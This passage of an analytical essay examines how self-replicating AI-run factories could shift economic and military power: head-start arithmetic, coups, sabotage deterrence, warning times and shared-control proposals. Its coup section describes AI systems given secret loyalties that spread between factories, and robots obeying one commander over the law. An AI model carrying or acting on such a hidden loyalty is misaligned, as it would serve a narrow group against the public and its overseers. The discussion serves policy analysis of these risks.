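| Anyone with a copy of the design | Can build a rival factory | Gradually, since each doubling leaves a latecomer further behind |

The suppliers' leverage grows at first, because each doubling of the factories also doubles the imports they need, but it disappears once the holder can make its own chips. The holder would therefore be wise to build a chip plant before a single large supplier can halt the growth, and the suppliers should name their terms before that plant opens.

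The host state keeps its leverage longest because the factories are on its territory. But if the state relies on them for most of its weapons, closing them would leave it defenceless.

### What a head start is worth

According to Binder, a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's production. In general, if industry doubles every *d* years, a lead of *L* years multiplies the leader's production relative to its rival's by 2^(*L*/*d*). A rival that starts with *m* times as much industry cancels *d* × log₂(*m*) years of that lead. In Binder's example, a rival that started with three times as much would cancel 1.6 of the two years, and the leader would end up only a third larger.

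| Doubling time | Growth during a two-year lead, on paper | Lead cancelled by a rival with three times the industry |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4-fold | 1.6 years |
| One month | 17 million-fold | 7 weeks |
| Ten days | Nearly 10 billion trillion-fold | 16 days |

A rival's existing industry matters a great deal if self-replicating production takes a year to double, but very little if it takes a month. China's manufacturing output is more than one and a half times America's. If production doubled yearly, that advantage would offset at least seven months of an American lead.

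Small differences in growth rate also matter. If the leader starts a third larger than its rival but doubles every 14 months while the rival doubles every 12, the rival catches up in just under three years.

Factories could not reach the larger numbers in the table, because land and minerals would run out first. A fast lead would therefore be temporary. A leader that filled its own territory with factories would have to stop, and a rival two years behind could then fill its own. The leader's actions during those two years would matter more than the size of its calculated lead.

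### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain what Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. A country that produces eight times as much as another today will still do so after any number of doublings. Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy work this way because they assume fixed production methods, and a large set of factories doubles no faster than a small one.

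Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, for instance because a larger economy can do more research. He uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose one country produces 60 units and everyone else together produces 40, and the leader's first doubling takes a year. After that year the leader produces 120 units and the others 60. After 1.8 years it produces 600 and they produce 100, so its share of world output has risen from 60% to 86%.

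By the same formula, a leader that starts with less than half of world output is at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. Forethought thinks the United States could pass 50% by leading in AI, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

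The leader would also have to stop relying on other countries for essential goods, such as the machines that make advanced chips. In the essay's hypothetical, a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If only the leader lost that much output, it would be set back 1.6 doublings, the same disadvantage as facing a rival with three times its industry. At ten days per doubling, the setback would last 16 days, which a government might accept. At a year per doubling, it would last 1.6 years, long enough for voters to notice.

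Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while other countries can buy a robot and take it apart. He expects American AI companies to compete for foreign customers, since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. A German company might use an American AI system to learn how to build self-replicating robots in Germany, and the next generation of robots would then be in Germany too. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated government effort that would hurt American companies.

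A single holder would find it easier to refuse such sales than a country full of competing firms would, but would start with far less industry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets. He thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. His claim about leaks is plausible for later inventions but less so for the first factory, because people have to build it and can learn how it works.

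RAND frames the dispute as whether rivals will invest and imitate until early leads erode, as economists usually expect, or whether advanced AI could let a leader entrench itself. On the usual view, the main uncertainty is how quickly the technology spreads. Self-replication makes that speed more important, because a rival that takes three years to imitate the leader could fall three doublings behind or more than a hundred, depending on how fast the factories replicate.

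Growth eventually stops when resources run out, which would give other countries time to catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. That would make an existing lead permanent, but would increase it only if the first country to arrive could keep the others out.

Dominance might not require such a large share of the economy. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from the roughly 30 years economies have recently taken to double. The conversion is doubtful because output and technology don't always go together. India produces several times as much as Britain, after adjusting for prices, but isn't decades ahead in technology. Factories that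 copied themselves without improving their technology would give a country more weapons of the kinds it already had.

### Would authoritarian states build faster?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that authoritarian states might have an advantage once AI progress depends on building more mines, power stations and chip factories. They name China and Saudi Arabia as countries that could expand industry quickly, and add that authoritarian governments might keep savings higher.

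Saving makes a large difference to growth. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested everything would be four times as large after five years as one that started at the same size and reinvested half. A government that could make its citizens postpone consumption would cancel a rival's two-year head start within those five years.

Democracies that feel threatened can also make their citizens put off consumption. US spending on the Second World War peaked at around two-fifths of the country's output. A private holder who reinvested everything would have the same advantage as a dictator, even in a democracy.

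The historical evidence doesn't favour dictators in general. *Researchers find vast gains in productivity after countries democratize* (Dizikes, 2019) describes a study, co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which found that countries that became democracies had about 20% more output after 25 years than they would have had under authoritarian rule. But an automated economy could make up that difference, about a quarter of a doubling, in three months. The researchers also attributed part of the gain to better schooling, which would not raise output in a factory without workers.

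Faster permits and higher savings are therefore an advantage, though they may not be enough. Davidson and his colleagues expect this kind of growth to spread power more widely than growth driven by software alone, because it needs chips, minerals and equipment from many countries. Even a dictator who can order a steelworks to open next month can't make a Dutch company sell the machines for a chip plant.

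### Rulers without workers or soldiers

Self-replicating industry could make a government less dependent on its own people. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. He compares citizens to horses, which people kept in large numbers only until engines could do their work.

A government that owned self-replicating factories could stop depending on taxpayers well before automation had doubled the economy. American federal revenue is about $5 trillion a year, or a sixth of national output, and more than four-fifths of it comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals. At today's ratio of capital to output, automated industry worth about a sixth of present American capital could produce $5 trillion worth of goods a year. The government might need more industry than that, because the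 price of factory goods would fall as they became plentiful.

The need for cooperation has also protected governments from being overthrown. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines had run the ministries, railways and power stations, a strike would have achieved much less.

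In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson is interviewed about a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that were much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

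An oracle's holder would begin with the last of these. Self-replicating factories would then supply the machines needed for the first, since software can't patrol a street or guard a power station by itself. A secret loyalty could spread from one factory to the next like Ken Thompson's hidden password, and it might serve an engineer the holder had never suspected.

A conspirator who needs 10,000 soldiers has to worry that one of them will talk. Each soldier can also see whether the others are hesitating, so the disloyal ones can discover that there are many of them. With 10,000 robots instead, the conspirator has nobody to persuade once the software is installed. The robots could refuse only if somebody had built them to put the law ahead of their commander's orders.

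### How far the comparison with oil states goes

Binder writes that rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Political scientists have tested the claim about oil for decades, with mixed results.

Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and reported in 2001 that states that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money let rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons might only show that oil states had been undemocratic to begin with. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, and did not find that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian.

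Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and the money started going to the rulers. If this explanation is right, the effect of an automated economy would depend on who collects the income, because a state monopoly would free a government from relying on its people in a way that a thousand independent factory owners would not.

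Institutions that exist before the money arrives also seem to matter. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. But Venezuela, which already depended on oil income when it became a democracy in 1958, turned authoritarian in this century. The evidence suggests that such income helps rulers who control it stay in power. There is less evidence that it destroys democracies by itself.

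Full automation would make rulers less dependent on workers than oil does. Oil states still need drillers, clerks and soldiers. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's production by well over half, which helped bring down the Shah. Rulers with self-replicating factories and robot soldiers would face no such strike, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

The people who are powerful now might not be the ones who benefit. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist quoted by the interviewer Robert Wiblin, points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings became figureheads. A government could similarly lose control to a factory's holder if it saw the first few factories as an ordinary business.

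### Seizure, sabotage and theft

The host government has the simplest ways to stop the factories. It can refuse a grid connection, tax the output or take over the site. Governments can act quickly when they are alarmed and have a suitable law. As Binder mentions, the American government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so.

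A growing factory would be hard to hide from them. A gigawatt of the lightweight solar film described earlier would cover 25 square kilometres, and after five doublings the film would cover 800, an area larger than Singapore. The panels would be visible in satellite images, and anyone selling the holder copper or aluminium would know about the orders.

Foreign governments can attack a project even though they can't revoke its permits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state won't let a rival gain complete dominance through AI if it can sabotage the rival's project first. It would begin by spying. It could then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the work, openly attack the cooling and power systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. They argue that the expectation of sabotage should deter all sides from seeking dominance,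 and call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during that time.

This argument fits a seed factory well, because a seed is a single site that takes years to build. It fits less well after ten doublings, when there are about 1,000 factories. A raid that destroyed 90% of them would set the holder back 3.3 doublings. The survivors would replace the losses in a little over three years if they doubled yearly, but in 33 days if they doubled every ten days. To keep the number of factories constant, the attackers would have to destroy half of them every doubling time. They would do better to attack something all the factories depended on, such as the only chip plant.

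Deterrence also depends on rivals knowing when to act. A factory that doubles every year gives them no single moment that obviously justifies a war, since each year's growth looks much like ordinary industrial success. If the holder is a state with nuclear weapons, attacking it is dangerous at any stage. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish between a lead that lets a state subdue others but leaves nuclear deterrence intact and a lead that overturns deterrence. Large numbers of drones and ships might be enough for the first kind of lead. Overturning deterrence would need something like a defence against nearly all incoming missiles, which factories could mass-produce only if somebody had found a design that worked.

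Theft could undo a lead without any fighting. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of plans spies took from the American project. A stolen factory design would be more useful early than late, because the thief would still have to build a seed. Stealing a complete machine would save that time if it were small enough to move. A 50-kilogram Autofac would fit in a van, though the thief would still need the parts it can't make. If the holder already had 1,000 of them, the thief would be about ten doublings behind, which means ten years, ten months or 100 days, depending on the doubling time.

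### Would anyone act in time?

Whether these responses matter depends on how much the factories grow before the responses take effect. The delays below are guesses, and the last three columns give the growth during each delay.

| Response | Delay | Doubling every year | Every month | Every ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under an existing law | One month | 6% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
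| New law or planned attack | Six months | 1.4-fold | 64-fold | 300,000-fold |
| Rival builds a seed from a stolen design | Five years | 32-fold | Stopped by physical limits | Stopped by physical limits |

Forethought puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If governments ignore the factories until they are worth 1% of that, or $4 trillion, the holder needs 6.6 more doublings to match the rest of the world's capital. Governments would have more than six and a half years to respond if the factories doubled yearly, six and a half months if they doubled monthly, and 66 days if they doubled every ten days.

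Governments would have much less time if the holder wanted weapons. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. With about $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, as in America today, automated industry worth about $7 trillion could produce that much in a year. Industry worth $4 trillion, or 1% of the world's capital, would reach that size in less than one doubling. The warning time would then be about nine months, three weeks or eight days, depending on the doubling time. Governments would have somewhat longer than this because the holder would also need to convert the factories and make the weapons, but 1% of the world's capital is still dangerously late to start paying attention.

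With yearly doubling, governments and rivals have time to use all of these responses, and the main risk is that they don't bother. With monthly doubling, they have time only for measures they have already planned and authorised. With doubling every ten days, they would need to settle the rules before anyone switched on the first factory.

No published design for a whole economy doubles in ten days. A real system would probably take about a year to double at first, then speed up as it improved. The slow start would give some warning, but it could also mislead officials, who might see a factory double once in its first year and plan for only one doubling in the second.

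Forethought works through a similar race for a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If the company bought $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for the nine months before its rivals caught up, it would have $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world. If the capital doubled yearly, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely so early, but later added that it was more plausible if AI software had first improved very rapidly. He still thought a company would have to lobby hard to keep its own government from stepping in.

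### Proposals for sharing control

Letting rivals check what the factories are for could reduce the danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections of AI projects so that states can tell threatening ones from ordinary services. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing its secrets. Factories would be easier to inspect than AI projects in that their power, ore and products are large enough to measure from outside. But a plant that makes tractors can switch to armoured vehicles, so an inspector who finds tractors this month learns little about what the plant will make next month.

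Governments could also share the income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and a state could give every citizen shares in its automated factories. This would prevent poverty, but it wouldn't replace the power to strike, since a ruler with robot soldiers could cancel the dividend. Citizens would be safer if the robots refused unlawful orders and if several independent bodies had tested them for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend both for AI systems generally.

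Joint ownership would go further. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, Rose Hadshar discusses an "Intelsat model" for an international AI project, which would treat the technology as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members held votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member's share began at about 61% and fell as others joined. Countries that owned part of a factory system and received part of its output would have less reason to sabotage it.

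Unlike satellites, the factories can reproduce, so a member that seized the tenth of the jointly owned factories on its own territory could rebuild the whole system in 3.3 doublings. The members could guard against this by making every factory depend on a part that no country made alone, but the supply of that part would then limit how fast all the factories could grow.
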